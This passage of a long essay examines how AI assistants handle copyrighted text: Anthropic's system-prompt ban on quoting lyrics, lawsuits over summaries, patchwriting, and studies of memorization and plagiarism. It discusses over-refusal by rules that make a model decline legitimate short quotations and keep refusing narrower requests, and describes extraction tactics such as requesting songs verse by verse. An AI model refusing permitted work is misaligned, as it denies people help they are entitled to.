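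Free availability is an awkward factor to apply to copying. It makes sense for a question about household chemicals, because an answer that is already in every library does little extra harm. But a magazine may earn money from each visit to its website, so it loses a little whenever someone reads one of its free essays through Claude instead. Advocate General Szpunar rejected a similar argument from Google, that publishers who post articles for free have agreed to let chatbots reuse them. An essay being free to read seems a better reason to give the user a link than to give them a copy.

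The constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a message and choosing the reply that would be best across the group. People who ask for the end of a magazine essay might include a subscriber who has lost the issue, a student writing about the argument, someone avoiding the subscription fee, and the occasional newsletter writer. A sentence or two from the ending, with the essayist's name and a link, would help most of them without replacing the essay.

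That reply also fits the constitution's guidance on intellectual property. Anthropic asks Claude to care about creators' rights and not to help people infringe them, but to recognise that most engagement with existing works is legitimate, including analysis, brief quotation and parody. By September 2026 Anthropic was giving Claude a much stricter instruction.

### "In whole or in part"

A *system prompt* is the standing instructions that a company gives its model before the user's first message. Anthropic publishes the main system prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps. Developers who build products on the same model write their own prompts, so a rule in Anthropic's prompts applies to its website and apps but not to every use of Claude.

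Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) includes the prompt dated September 1, 2026, for what was then the company's most capable generally available model. The section on refusals, which also covers weapons, illegal drugs and malicious software, tells Claude not to copy out lyrics, poetry or extracts from books and articles, "in whole or in part". The ban includes a song's last lines, its chorus, and its melody written out note by note.

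Under this rule, Claude should plainly decline to provide the essay's closing paragraphs, or even the best sentence from them. The rule has no exception for credited quotations or for works whose owners let anyone copy them. It therefore covers Wikipedia articles, even though their licence allows reuse with credit and Anthropic presumably wouldn't mind if Claude quoted one.

Once Claude has declined, it must decline narrower or reworded versions of the request for the rest of the conversation, and offer to describe or analyse the work instead. This rule is probably aimed at users who fail to get a whole song and then ask for it verse by verse. Anthropic's ban also applies when a user pastes in a song line by line and describes it as their own.

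The exception is for song lyrics and poems first published before 1929, such as a Keats ode. Claude must rely on its own knowledge of the publication date, not on what the user says, and decline if it is unsure. The cut-off is slightly stricter than American law, under which copyright in works published in 1929 and 1930 has also expired. In other countries it can be too loose. Bertolt Brecht's German words for "Mack the Knife" date from 1928, but he died in 1956, so they remain in copyright in Germany until the end of 2026. The exception also mentions only lyrics and poems. On a literal reading, Claude could recite a Shakespeare sonnet but not a page from a novel whose author died in 1870. This is surely unintended, and a model applying the rule sensibly would ignore it, but it shows how hard it is to write a short rule about copying.

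The prompt applies the same approach to pictures, including ones Claude draws by writing code. Claude may not draw a known character, even in a new pose or style, although it may write stories about fictional characters. Anthropic's example is a parent who wants a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude recognises Sonic, declines in one sentence and draws a skateboarding axolotl instead.

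The programmer and blogger Simon Willison tried that request. He reports in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026) that Claude refused to draw Sonic and offered a "grinning comet-tailed skateboarding axolotl", repeating the example in Anthropic's instruction word for word. This copying harms nobody, but it suggests that a model can obey a rule about one kind of copying without any general tendency to avoid repeating text. One trial with the prompt's own example is also very weak evidence of how Claude handles requests that Anthropic didn't foresee.

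Willison also found that the published prompt is incomplete. When he asked Claude about a tool for ending conversations, it described instructions that don't appear there and said that other unpublished blocks cover matters such as web search and citation. Claude's account of its own instructions may be wrong, but if it is right, outsiders can't read the rules for retrieved text, which matter most when somebody asks for a recent essay.

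### The music publishers' suit

Willison compared the prompt with the one for the previous model, Claude Fable 5, and found that the paragraph on lyrics was new. He noted that it was added within days of the news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic. He said the publishers were suing over the use of song lyric databases in training, and he doubted that the timing was a coincidence.

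This is Willison's inference, and Anthropic gave no reason in the paragraph. The inference is plausible, especially because the paragraph starts with song lyrics and describes attempts to extract them in such detail. But other music publishers had been suing Anthropic over lyrics since 2023, so the legal risk wasn't new. Refusing to recite songs also wouldn't end a suit about training, though it might keep the company from adding to the complaint.

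A dispute about lyrics doesn't obviously explain the rules on pictures, such as the ban on drawing Sonic. Willison suggests that Claude may have become good enough at drawing with code for such pictures to matter.

OpenAI has been more open about its motives. One of the three goals in the 2025 Model Spec was to maintain the company's "license to operate by protecting it from legal and reputational harm". In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic similarly asks the model to consider legal, financial and reputational harm to the company. These are ordinary business reasons and don't show that the rules are wrong, but they explain why a company might refuse things that a fair-minded author would allow. Companies get sued for copying too much and are hardly ever sued for being too cautious about quoting.

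### Why an assistant might be right to refuse

Disclosure mainly helps the user, while refusal helps the author, the publisher and later readers. If the assistant declines to copy the essay, the magazine keeps control of the text, the essayist keeps the readers, and the newsletter's subscribers can't mistake the assistant's copy for the user's own writing. Only the user loses, and the assistant can reduce that loss by naming the essay and linking to it. None of this helps Smith much, because a model that never recites a passage can still reproduce her argument in new sentences.

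The most convincing reason for refusing is the scale of the reuse. Each user, like a German parent who wanted a birthday song, sees only their own harmless request, so the AI company is better placed to notice how much text is being reused overall.

It is also hard to allow short quotations without allowing long ones. If the assistant will give anybody one line of a song, a patient user can get all of a forty-line song in forty requests, each of which looks like a lawful quotation. A rule applied to each request separately can't prevent this. Anthropic's ban on quoting any part of a song does, and so would a limit on the total quoted from each work in a conversation, which would still let people have a single line.

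An assistant also can't check some of the claims users make. Anyone can type "I wrote this song" or "the magazine gave me permission", and if those words were enough to get the text, everyone would soon know to type them. OpenAI made the same point about its ban on tailored political persuasion. In its example, a user asks for persuasion tailored to his own age and family. OpenAI explains that if the model agreed, people could get round the ban by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

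This argument justifies disbelieving users about permission or authorship better than it justifies disbelieving them about dates. Only the user and the magazine may know about a private agreement, but the year a poem came out is public. Claude has a web search feature that users can turn on, so if a user insists that a poem dates from 1922 and Claude isn't sure, looking it up would be more sensible than declining.

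Finally, the company may be liable for what the assistant produces. The Munich court rejected OpenAI's argument that its users were responsible for the lyrics they had requested. If other courts agree, a company won't be able to protect itself by warning users that the text belongs to somebody else. It will have to stop the model from producing the text or pay for a licence.

A licence would remove most of these reasons to refuse. If Anthropic paid publishers for the right to display lyrics, the parent could have the birthday song and the songwriter would be paid. So the case for refusal is partly about what companies should do until they have permission, and it is weakest for texts whose owners would gladly sell that permission.

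### What refusal gets wrong

A user can find the words of almost any popular song with one search, in perhaps ten seconds, so people often object that the refusals are pointless. But some lyrics sites pay for their licences, so sending the user there can leave the songwriter better off than answering the question. The objection is therefore much stronger against a bare refusal than against one that includes a link.

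The ban on quoting any part of a work is harder to defend. Critics, teachers and ordinary readers need to quote to make a point about the wording. Suppose a student asks why the last line of a poem from 1950 is so unsettling. Under the September prompt, Claude may analyse the poem but may not quote the line. The student then has to keep the book open to follow the answer, or trust that Claude is describing the right line. Quoting one line in an explanation doesn't reduce sales of the poem, and courts are generally sympathetic to short quotations for criticism. Anthropic's own constitution counts this kind of quotation as legitimate.

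The rule about continued refusal can also punish people for behaving well. Suppose the newsletter writer accepts Claude's refusal, then decides to criticise the essay's conclusion instead of reprinting it. The writer now wants to quote only one sentence, for a new purpose, and intends to name the essayist. This request is better on every ground considered here, but the rule requires Claude to treat it as a narrower version of the one it declined.

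Translation is a more mixed case. Someone who wants to know what a favorite Portuguese song means isn't trying to avoid paying anybody, but a complete translation is a version of the song, and copyright owners normally control translations as well as copies. OpenAI's rule on supplied text dealt with this fairly well. It let the listener paste in the lyrics and get them in English, without making the model a source of lyrics for people who didn't have them. Anthropic's paragraph has no such allowance, though it doesn't mention translation either.

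The companies differ most over users' own work. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the model would help a songwriter with the second verse of a song she had already released, because it was to assume that she had the rights to what she pasted in. Under Anthropic's prompt, the model might refuse her if she pasted the song one line at a time and explained that it was hers. (The prompt does allow "a person's own artwork or logo", so it treats designers with more trust than songwriters.) Songwriters whose songs became popular are the most likely to have trouble, while an unknown songwriter with an unpublished draft is less likely to, because the model won't recognise the lines.

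OpenAI's model helps some people who are lying about their rights, but only with text they already have. Claude refuses some people who are telling the truth, to stop a trick that gains the user very little if they really are supplying all the words. OpenAI's mistake seems less harmful for supplied text, but that changes for memorised text, because the model would be giving the user something they didn't have.

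OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* lists respect for user freedom among the Spec's aims. That is a good reason to want narrow refusals, but it isn't evidence that the models' refusals are narrow.

### Checking the refusals

Researchers call it *over-refusal* when a model declines something it ought to do. Examples are easy to find in the wording of a rule, as above, but they don't show how often real users encounter the problem, because a model may quote a line of poetry despite its instructions or refuse to quote one that its instructions allow.

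Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. They used 596 short conversations that covered 225 specific points. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, compared each reply with the Spec and a short marking guide, and scored it from 1 to 7. The researchers took the median of five scores and counted only a 6 or a 7 as compliance. On this measure GPT-4o complied 72 percent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent. (GPT-5 Thinking was therefore top in an exam that it had marked, though people had checked the marking guides against their own judgements of sample replies.)

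These totals include both kinds of error. The Spec labels many needless refusals as violations, such as withholding the phone number of Toronto's mayor's office on privacy grounds. So an overall compliance rate of 87 percent doesn't show whether a model recites too many songs or refuses too many quotations. The test also averaged fewer than three conversations per point, too few to measure one rule reliably. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't reflect how often each situation comes up or how much it matters. The conversations were also simple and everyday, without the tricks that Anthropic's paragraph on lyrics was written to stop.

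A useful test of over-refusal would be easy to design. It could include requests that a model should fulfil, such as one line of a modern poem to discuss, a page of Dickens, a paragraph from an openly licensed article, and help with a song the tester wrote. These would be mixed with requests it should refuse, such as those for whole songs and chapters. A model that refused everything would fail the first group despite a perfect score on the second. Without both groups, a company can't tell whether a new rule has made its model more careful or just less helpful.

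Companies also use safeguards besides the model's own judgement. Anthropic tells Claude that it may receive automatic reminders when a classifier, a program that sorts messages into categories, detects something relevant. One is called "ip_reminder", presumably for intellectual property. OpenAI mentioned blocking particular requests, monitoring for unusual activity and acting on reports of unauthorised content.

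GitHub's "Block" setting for Copilot, which withholds matching code, is a more direct kind of filter, sometimes called a recitation filter. Unlike an instruction in a system prompt, it can catch copied text that the model doesn't recognise as copied. But such a filter only compares text. If it found a sentence from the essay in an answer, the match wouldn't show whether the newsletter writer planned to argue with the sentence or present it as their own.

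## The view that the assistant should use its own words

A recitation filter wouldn't catch an answer that restates the essay's argument in new words, and many people think it shouldn't. They want the assistant to use a source as a good writer would, by understanding the argument and then writing something new. The newsletter writer who asked for the last three paragraphs would get a couple of sentences, in the assistant's own words, about how the essay ends.

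OpenAI's defence of ChatGPT in court rests partly on this view. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that the company trains its models to create new text, not to reproduce protected expression, and teaches them to refuse requests for copyrighted text. The Associated Press takes a similar view of how its reporters should use other outlets' stories.

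The law lets anyone repeat ideas and facts, so a summary in the assistant's own words rarely needs permission. It is also often more useful than an excerpt. The last 400 words of a 3,000-word essay may make little sense to subscribers who haven't read the first 2,600, and a summary can fill in what they missed. The magazine also keeps its market, because anyone who wants the essayist's own prose still has to get it from the magazine.

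New words don't always serve the user, though. Someone who wants to know what a contract requires needs the exact wording. Rewording also introduces errors, such as Gemini's made-up measurements for the dolphin pool. If the assistant misstates the essayist's conclusion and attributes it to them, that may harm them more than copying the paragraphs would have.

The argument about the market depends on why people read the original. People read an essay partly for the writing, so a summary leaves them a reason to read the essay itself. But a one-sentence summary of a news story about a road closure may give readers everything they wanted, in which case the publisher loses the visit.

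### One sentence, three versions

Suppose the magazine essay is about library closures and includes this sentence:

> When a town closes its library, its schools, clinic and courts end up spending more than the town saved.

The idea is that closing a library moves costs to other public services. The expression is the essayist's description of those costs as a bill that arrives elsewhere with interest. US copyright protects only the expression. Lemley (2024), in *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down*, calls this the most fundamental limit on the scope of copyright, because it stops an author from controlling a whole concept or genre. The Supreme Court also relies on it to reconcile copyright with freedom of speech.

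The rule is much older than the current Copyright Act. Charles Selden had published a book explaining a bookkeeping system, and in *Baker v. Selden* (1879) the Supreme Court held that copyright in the book "lays no foundation for an exclusive claim to the art itself". Other people could use the system and explain it in their own books.

An assistant might rework the library sentence in any of these ways:

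- **Swapped words:** "A city that shuts its library doesn't keep the cash; it forwards the invoice, plus interest, to the classrooms, the hospital and the judges."
- **Paraphrase:** "Shutting a library is a false economy, since other public services later have to deal with problems it would have prevented."
- **Summary:** "Library closures cost more than they save."

A lawsuit over one sentence is unlikely, so the legal column below covers the case where the assistant treats all three closing paragraphs the same way.

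| Version | Academic standards | US copyright law |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped words | Plagiarism without credit; with credit but no quotation marks, poor practice at best | Probably infringes unless it is fair use, because the sentence structure and the metaphor survive |
| Paraphrase | Acceptable with credit; without it, plagiarism if the argument is distinctive | Probably lawful, though less safe if it follows the essay's images and examples in order |
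| Summary | Acceptable with credit; may not need any, because so many people have made the same claim | Lawful |

Credit affects the academic verdict on all three versions, but not the legal verdict on any of them.

Expression can also include more than wording. In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), a playwright sued over a film that, like the play, was about a Jewish family and an Irish family whose children marry. Judge Learned Hand explained that anyone can restate a plot in more and more general terms until only an idea remains. He thought nobody could ever fix the point where this happens. The playwright lost because the two works shared little beyond a theme and some stock characters. This matters when an assistant summarises a novel, because a more detailed borrowing could infringe without repeating a single sentence.

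### Summaries in court

The authors suing OpenAI over their books also claim that ChatGPT's answers infringe their copyrights. On October 27, 2025, Judge Sidney Stein refused OpenAI's request to dismiss that claim. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025), the decision relied on two outputs about George R.R. Martin's novels, a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for an alternative sequel.

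Stein applied the "more discerning observer" test. Under the ordinary test, a court considers whether an average reader would overlook the differences between two works and conclude that one copied the other. When a work mixes protected and unprotected material, a court using the more discerning test ignores the unprotected part, such as stock themes and abstract ideas, and considers whether the rest is substantially similar. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) reports that Stein counted the novel's setting, plot and characters as protected. Stein thought that the summary conveyed the book's "overall tone and feel" and that a reasonable jury could find both outputs substantially similar to Martin's work.

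Stein had reached the opposite result earlier that year in *New York Times v. Microsoft*, a case about summaries of news articles. Those summaries repeated facts, which copyright doesn't protect, and differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025).

The distinction makes sense as law but doesn't match the harm very well. Hardly anyone who wanted to read a 300,000-word fantasy novel would settle for a synopsis, but a summary of a news story can easily replace the story. A company that followed only this distinction would be most careful with summaries of novels, which harm authors least.

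Stein decided only whether the claim could go ahead, and expressly left fair use open. Most of the other outputs were "significantly less detailed" than the two about Martin's books, according to a passage quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues opinion denying OpenAI's motion to dismiss claim* (2025), and Stein didn't assess them individually. Nothing in the decision suggests that a two-sentence description of a novel infringes.

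The case has since moved on to fair use. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked Stein in September 2026 to decide without a trial, and that the judge accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on November 6. *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (Authors Guild, 2026) reports that both sides had finished their written arguments by late November and that the court still had to schedule a hearing. The dispute covers 212 books and older models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini.

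OpenAI argues that ChatGPT's summaries are no different from those anyone can read free online and haven't hurt the market for the books. This is a reasonable point about harm, since a reader who only wanted to know the plot could already look it up, but it doesn't show that the summaries take none of Martin's expression. OpenAI also searched users' conversations for passages from the books. It counted only verbatim and near-verbatim text, so the search couldn't show how often ChatGPT retells a plot.

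News publishers won a similar ruling two weeks after the authors did. Condé Nast, The Atlantic, Forbes, the Guardian and others had sued Cohere, a Canadian company whose Command models answer business users' questions. They objected to what they called "substitutive summaries" of their articles. Cohere asked the court to dismiss that part of the claim, arguing that Command puts facts into new sentences. Judge Colleen McMahon (2025) refused on November 13, 2025, in *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*.

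Because Cohere was free to republish the facts, McMahon also used the more discerning test, looking only at what was original in the way the publishers had presented them. Under an earlier appeals court decision, reporting the same facts in a different arrangement, with different sentence structure and phrasing, doesn't infringe. But the publishers supplied 75 examples, and said 50 contained verbatim copies and the other 25 mixed verbatim copying with close paraphrase. In one, a request to "Tell me about the unknowability of the undecided voter" produced eight of the ten paragraphs of a New Yorker article, with very minor changes.

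Cohere suggested that copying about a fifth of an article generally isn't enough to infringe. McMahon rejected this because the same appeals court had said that a simple word count can't settle the question.

Most people wouldn't call a New Yorker article with a few words changed a summary. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025) agrees with the result but suggests that Cohere may have meant only outputs that copied no wording. If so, the ruling doesn't settle whether a short summary that really is in new words can infringe. Experts who spoke to Law360 for *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts* thought news publishers must show either that chatbots use their prose or that AI is diluting the market for journalism.

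Cohere had also been fairly open about its sources. One version of its chat interface had a panel called "Under the Hood", where users could see which documents an answer relied on and open the full text. The publishers treated this as a further infringement, because the panel displayed whole articles, including some behind paywalls. A link to each article would have identified the source just as well without giving users another copy.

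The parties are now exchanging evidence. A magistrate judge has ordered the publishers to hand over their policies on using AI in their newsrooms, according to Law360's *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies*.

### Patchwriting

The version of the library sentence with swapped words is patchwriting, Rebecca Moore Howard's term for copying a source's text and then replacing words, deleting words, or changing the grammar. Students often do this when they don't yet understand a text well enough to explain it any other way, which is why Howard saw it as part of learning.

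Many universities still class patchwriting as plagiarism, and others treat it as poor practice that a student has to correct. A citation alone doesn't fix it. If a student writes the "invoice, plus interest" sentence and cites the essay, readers will credit the essayist with the idea but the student with the sentence, even though the student contributed little beyond the synonyms. The teacher also can't tell whether the student understood the argument or only replaced some of its words.

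The same objection applies when no sentence matches the source. Suppose a student rewords a history article point by point, keeping its four examples in the same order and ending with its conclusion. Text-matching software might find nothing, but someone else chose the evidence and decided how it fitted together. A single citation at the end would suggest that only the last point came from the article.

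Howard's defence of students doesn't apply easily to an assistant. A student may patchwrite because it is the best they can do, but a current model can write a real paraphrase without difficulty. The user doesn't learn much from the model's patchwriting either.

Close paraphrase is sometimes what the user needs. A person who pastes in a letter from an insurer and asks for plain English wants every point, in the same order. Nobody will mistake the result for original work, and a freer version might omit the deadline for an appeal. Close paraphrase becomes a problem when somebody presents it as new writing.

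### Debts that rewording hides

One newsletter might print the essay's last three paragraphs under the line "this is from an existing essay", while another might print the same argument in the assistant's words with no note.

The first newsletter probably infringes copyright, and it doesn't credit the essayist. But its subscribers know that somebody else wrote the paragraphs, and they can probably find out who by searching for a sentence online. Subscribers to the second newsletter have no reason to suspect a source, and searching for a sentence wouldn't reveal one because the assistant's wording is new.

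So the second newsletter is more misleading, although it is the one copyright law allows. Quotation marks show which words a writer took from somebody else. Rewording removes the need for quotation marks but not the need to credit the argument, and unless the writer names the source, readers can't tell that the argument came from someone else. Posner's account of plagiarism as concealment supports this judgement, at least where subscribers care whose argument they are reading.

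The magazine might well prefer the second newsletter, since it leaves people a reason to read the essay. The essayist might prefer either one. An essayist who cares most about the prose may hate to see it reprinted without their name, while one who spent two years working out the argument may mind the rewording more.

If an AI company tries to prevent copying by training its model to avoid matching text and filtering out the matches that remain, but does nothing to make the model name its sources, the model may produce more uncredited paraphrase. Hosseini and Resnik had something like this in mind when they argued that plagiarism of ideas now matters more than verbatim plagiarism.

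An assistant needn't credit anyone for a common opinion. When its answer follows one essay from beginning to end, it can be honest about its source and still use its own words by giving the essayist's name and the title, then writing its own summary. This gives the user only a few more words to read, avoids most of the copyright risk, and lets subscribers find the original.

### AI-written research proposals

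*All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025), a study of plagiarism in AI-written research, found that rewording can hide borrowing even from specialists. In an earlier study by Si and colleagues, experts who rated research proposals judged the AI's ideas more novel than those of human researchers. Gupta and Pruthi suspected that people who are scoring novelty don't look very hard for sources, so they recruited 13 experts in language technology and told them to assume that each document was plagiarised and search for the original.

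Of the 50 documents the experts examined, 36 were new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi had generated with Si and colleagues' software and the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other 14 were examples that earlier researchers had published to show what their systems could do: four proposals from Si and colleagues, and ten papers by The AI Scientist, a program that carries out and writes up whole research projects.

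Each document got a score from 1 (completely original) to 5. A 5 meant the proposed method matched, part by part, the methods in one or two existing papers. A 4 meant much of the method was a mixture from two or three papers. Gupta and Pruthi counted both as plagiarism, and emailed the earlier papers' authors to check.

Those authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24 percent. Including the cases in which Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the authors, the total was 18, or 36 percent. Confirmed cases were more common among the published examples (five of 14) than among the new proposals (seven of 36).

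One of Si and colleagues' examples was a proposed way to measure how uncertain a language model is about its answers. Every part of the method corresponded to a part of a 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues, but the terms were different. Lin and colleagues' "weighted adjacency matrix" (a table of how strongly items are connected) had become a "resonance graph". The experts in the original study hadn't noticed the match, but Lin and colleagues confirmed it.

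Gupta and Pruthi didn't give the experts any human proposals to examine with the same suspicion, so their results don't show that AI plagiarises more than people do. Telling people to assume plagiarism may also lead them to find too much of it. In four cases the source papers' authors lowered the experts' score by two points or more, and the final figures reflect this. But these authors have their own bias, since researchers may be quick to recognise their work in somebody else's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the 24 percent figure isn't a reliable guide to current models.

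A match also doesn't prove that the model took the method from the paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), by The AI Scientist's developers, acknowledges that some of the program's ideas may be reinventions of earlier ones. It also describes an idea that the program had before a human team won acclaim for the same one. But coincidence is a poor explanation when a whole method matches part by part. The software that Gupta and Pruthi used begins by retrieving related papers, so some of the borrowed methods may have come from text the model had just been given.

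Asking for references didn't solve the problem. When Gupta and Pruthi told models to include citations in informal trials, the models mostly cited a few well-known papers. A proposal could therefore have a respectable list of references and still omit the paper it follows.

### Looking for reworded copies

Next, Gupta and Pruthi tested whether software could find the sources. They needed plagiarised proposals whose origins they knew, so they had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers. They couldn't use Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it refused to plagiarise. Yet the same model had written the new proposals in the first experiment, including the seven confirmed cases, so its refusal to copy on request did not prevent it from copying unasked.

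When the researchers gave a model both the disguised proposal and the original paper, it recognised the plagiarism about 89 percent of the time. When the model had to find the paper through an academic search engine, Claude recognised 51 percent of cases and GPT-4o 69 percent. When the models had only their training, Claude recognised 1 percent and GPT-4o 33 percent, though GPT-4o probably had an advantage because it had written the disguises. Turnitin, the plagiarism checker that many universities use, detected none of the 36 disguised proposals it was given, and OpenScholar, a research search tool, also detected none.

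So the models were fairly good at comparing two texts but often failed to find the right text to compare. This is encouraging for retrieved text, where the assistant already has the source, but much less so for memorised text.

The tools have improved a lot since then. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) tested several checks on 380 disguised copies of published work, and the two best caught 367 and 368 of them. These two wrongly rejected only 1.5 and 3.8 percent of ideas that researchers later published. Other checks rejected far too many. One rejected 98.5 percent of such ideas, which would make it useless to a researcher however many copies it caught. The study's new method searches separately for earlier versions of each claim in a proposal, so one familiar claim doesn't count against the rest. An assistant could use a similar method to credit one borrowed point in an otherwise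 original answer.

Finding the source remains an active research problem. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (2026) describes a contest in which teams test their software on AI-generated plagiarism, and several entries focus on retrieving the original text.

Fiction needs a different kind of test because a story can borrow a plot without borrowing a method or a claim. *CopyBench* (2024), an early attempt, prompted models to write original stories and checked the results for events, characters and text that matched popular copyrighted novels. *ISACL* (2025) tried to predict copying from the internal state of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. It predicted literal copying more accurately than borrowed characters and events, though the researchers had fewer examples of the latter.

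Counting shared events can't show whether a story has copied too much. Two novels may both contain a wedding, a murder and a disputed throne without either having borrowed from the other, as Hand's opinion about the two families would suggest. Someone still has to judge how distinctive the shared parts are, and for that they need to know which book to compare the story with.

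## Whether a model can tell that it is copying, and from whom

An assistant can name that book only if it can find out which one it is. It also has to notice that a paragraph comes from existing work before it can tell the user so, and to know who wrote it before it can credit the author. A rule to keep extracts short, or to decline to give them, has no effect when the assistant doesn't recognise the extract. It seems unfair to call the assistant's silence a breach of duty if it had no way of knowing, although the company behind it may be at fault if it could have built a check and didn't.

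Retrieved and supplied text come with a document that the assistant can point to. Memorised text doesn't, so it is much the hardest case.

### How likely a passage is

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the prompt and the tokens before it:

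P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Small changes in the probability of each token greatly change how likely a model is to reproduce a long passage exactly. If each token in a 50-token passage (a little under 40 words) has a probability of 0.99, the model will reproduce the whole passage with a probability of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. At 0.9 per token, that falls to about 0.005, or once in 200 attempts. The magazine essay's last three paragraphs come to roughly 530 tokens, so even at 0.99 per token the model would reproduce them exactly only about once in 200 attempts. It would need about 0.999 per token to succeed more often than not.

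Ordinary sentences can nearly always continue in several ways, so a long passage of new writing has a tiny probability. When a model gives a long, distinctive passage a high probability, it has almost certainly memorised that passage. The Munich court reasoned in a similar way about the song lyrics. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes the probabilities for such text as so sharply peaked that the output follows the original in practice.

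Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used this calculation to test 14 models whose parameters anyone can download on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several AI developers had trained on. They took 100-token passages starting every ten characters throughout each book, gave the model the first 50 tokens, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1 percent, which requires an average probability of about 0.87 per token. When they ran the same test on books published after the models were trained, only copyright notices and popular quotations met this threshold.

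Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, but there were large exceptions. The table shows how much of each of two books lay within a 50-token passage that the model would reproduce at least once in 100 attempts.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

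A book's presence in the training data doesn't show that a model can recite it. Llama 3.1 70B, which was trained on Books3, had memorised a Harry Potter book so thoroughly that Cooper and colleagues got nearly all of it by starting the model off with "Mr. and Mrs. D". Yet the same model had memorised only about 0.6 percent of randomly chosen passages from Books3. Meta could truthfully quote that average, but it wouldn't reassure J.K. Rowling, because the model can reproduce nearly all of her book.

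Popularity helps explain the pattern, but it doesn't determine how much of a book any one model has memorized. With the usual 50-token prompts, Cooper and colleagues could extract about 49 percent of *The Alchemist* from Llama 3.1 70B, but only 4 to 6 percent from models of similar size by DeepSeek and Alibaba. The amount also depends on the length of the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about an eighth of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts.

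These models are old and continue a text instead of chatting with a user, but researchers have also extracted books from commercial models.

Identifying whom a model copied is a separate problem from detecting that it copied, as one of the controls shows. Phi 4, a Microsoft model, had not trained on whole copyrighted books, but it could still reproduce four short stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. They included passages from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech, both of which Coates quotes. A program that matched Phi 4's output against Coates's book would have correctly detected copying but credited these quotations to Coates.

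### Copying that nobody asked for

All of those prompts came from the books. The relevant measure for users who asked for something new is how often a model copies without such prompts.

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta ordinary tasks, such as writing a travel post or a tutorial, and compared the answers with ten terabytes of web text. On average, 8 to 15 percent of the assistants' text belonged to strings of at least 50 characters that appeared word for word online. Fifty characters is only eight or nine words. Some of the matches were distinctive, but others were phrases like "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which no one would expect an assistant to credit.

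Longer matches were much rarer. About 2.5 percent of answers contained a matching string of 100 characters, and about 0.01 percent contained one of 1,000. The longest matches were mostly code, though Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes.

People also repeat stock phrases, so Aerni and colleagues compared the models with human writers on some of the same tasks. The typical human story or explanation contained no 50-character match with text on the web. Film reviews were an exception because some people had copied theirs. Of the 135 human reviews that were at least 80 percent unoriginal, 101 copied older reviews on the same site. The models also matched the web nearly twice as much when they wrote about news events from before their training ended as when they wrote about later ones, which suggests that they were reproducing memorized text as well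 as using stock phrases.

Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech made a stricter measurement two years later. For *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) they used three models whose entire training data is public, so they could check every output against the text the model had really learned from. They counted only matches of at least 50 tokens, several times longer than Aerni and colleagues' minimum:

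- When the prompt was an everyday sentence, 0.4 to 0.9 percent of outputs contained such a match.
- When it was a new sentence on the sort of subject the model had trained on, 1.4 to 2.8 percent did.
- When it was the opening of a real training document, 9 to 13.6 percent did.

With no prompt, the rate for one model reached 41 percent, but most of the matching text was standard material such as software licences, coding exercises and templates. When the prompts were everyday sentences, the long matches included Bible passages and reading-comprehension texts. Barmina and colleagues also found that a model given the opening of one document seldom continued with the rest of it. Most of the long matches came from a different document, so even someone who knew the prompt could easily have guessed the wrong source.

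These models also hadn't had the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and that training could raise or lower the rates. Two other results from 2026 suggest that long copies are rare in ordinary use. *Mimir* (2026) tested a small model on 1,000 ordinary prompts in English and Danish and found two matches of 50 tokens or more between its output and some 141 million training documents. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT models the titles and abstracts of published papers and had them write the rest. The models had probably seen some of the originals in training, but the longest passages their versions shared with the originals were entries in reference lists.

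None of these searches would find a close paraphrase. But if only about one answer in 150 contains a long word-for-word copy, a warning of such copying on every answer would be false for about 149 of every 150 answers.

### Searching the training data

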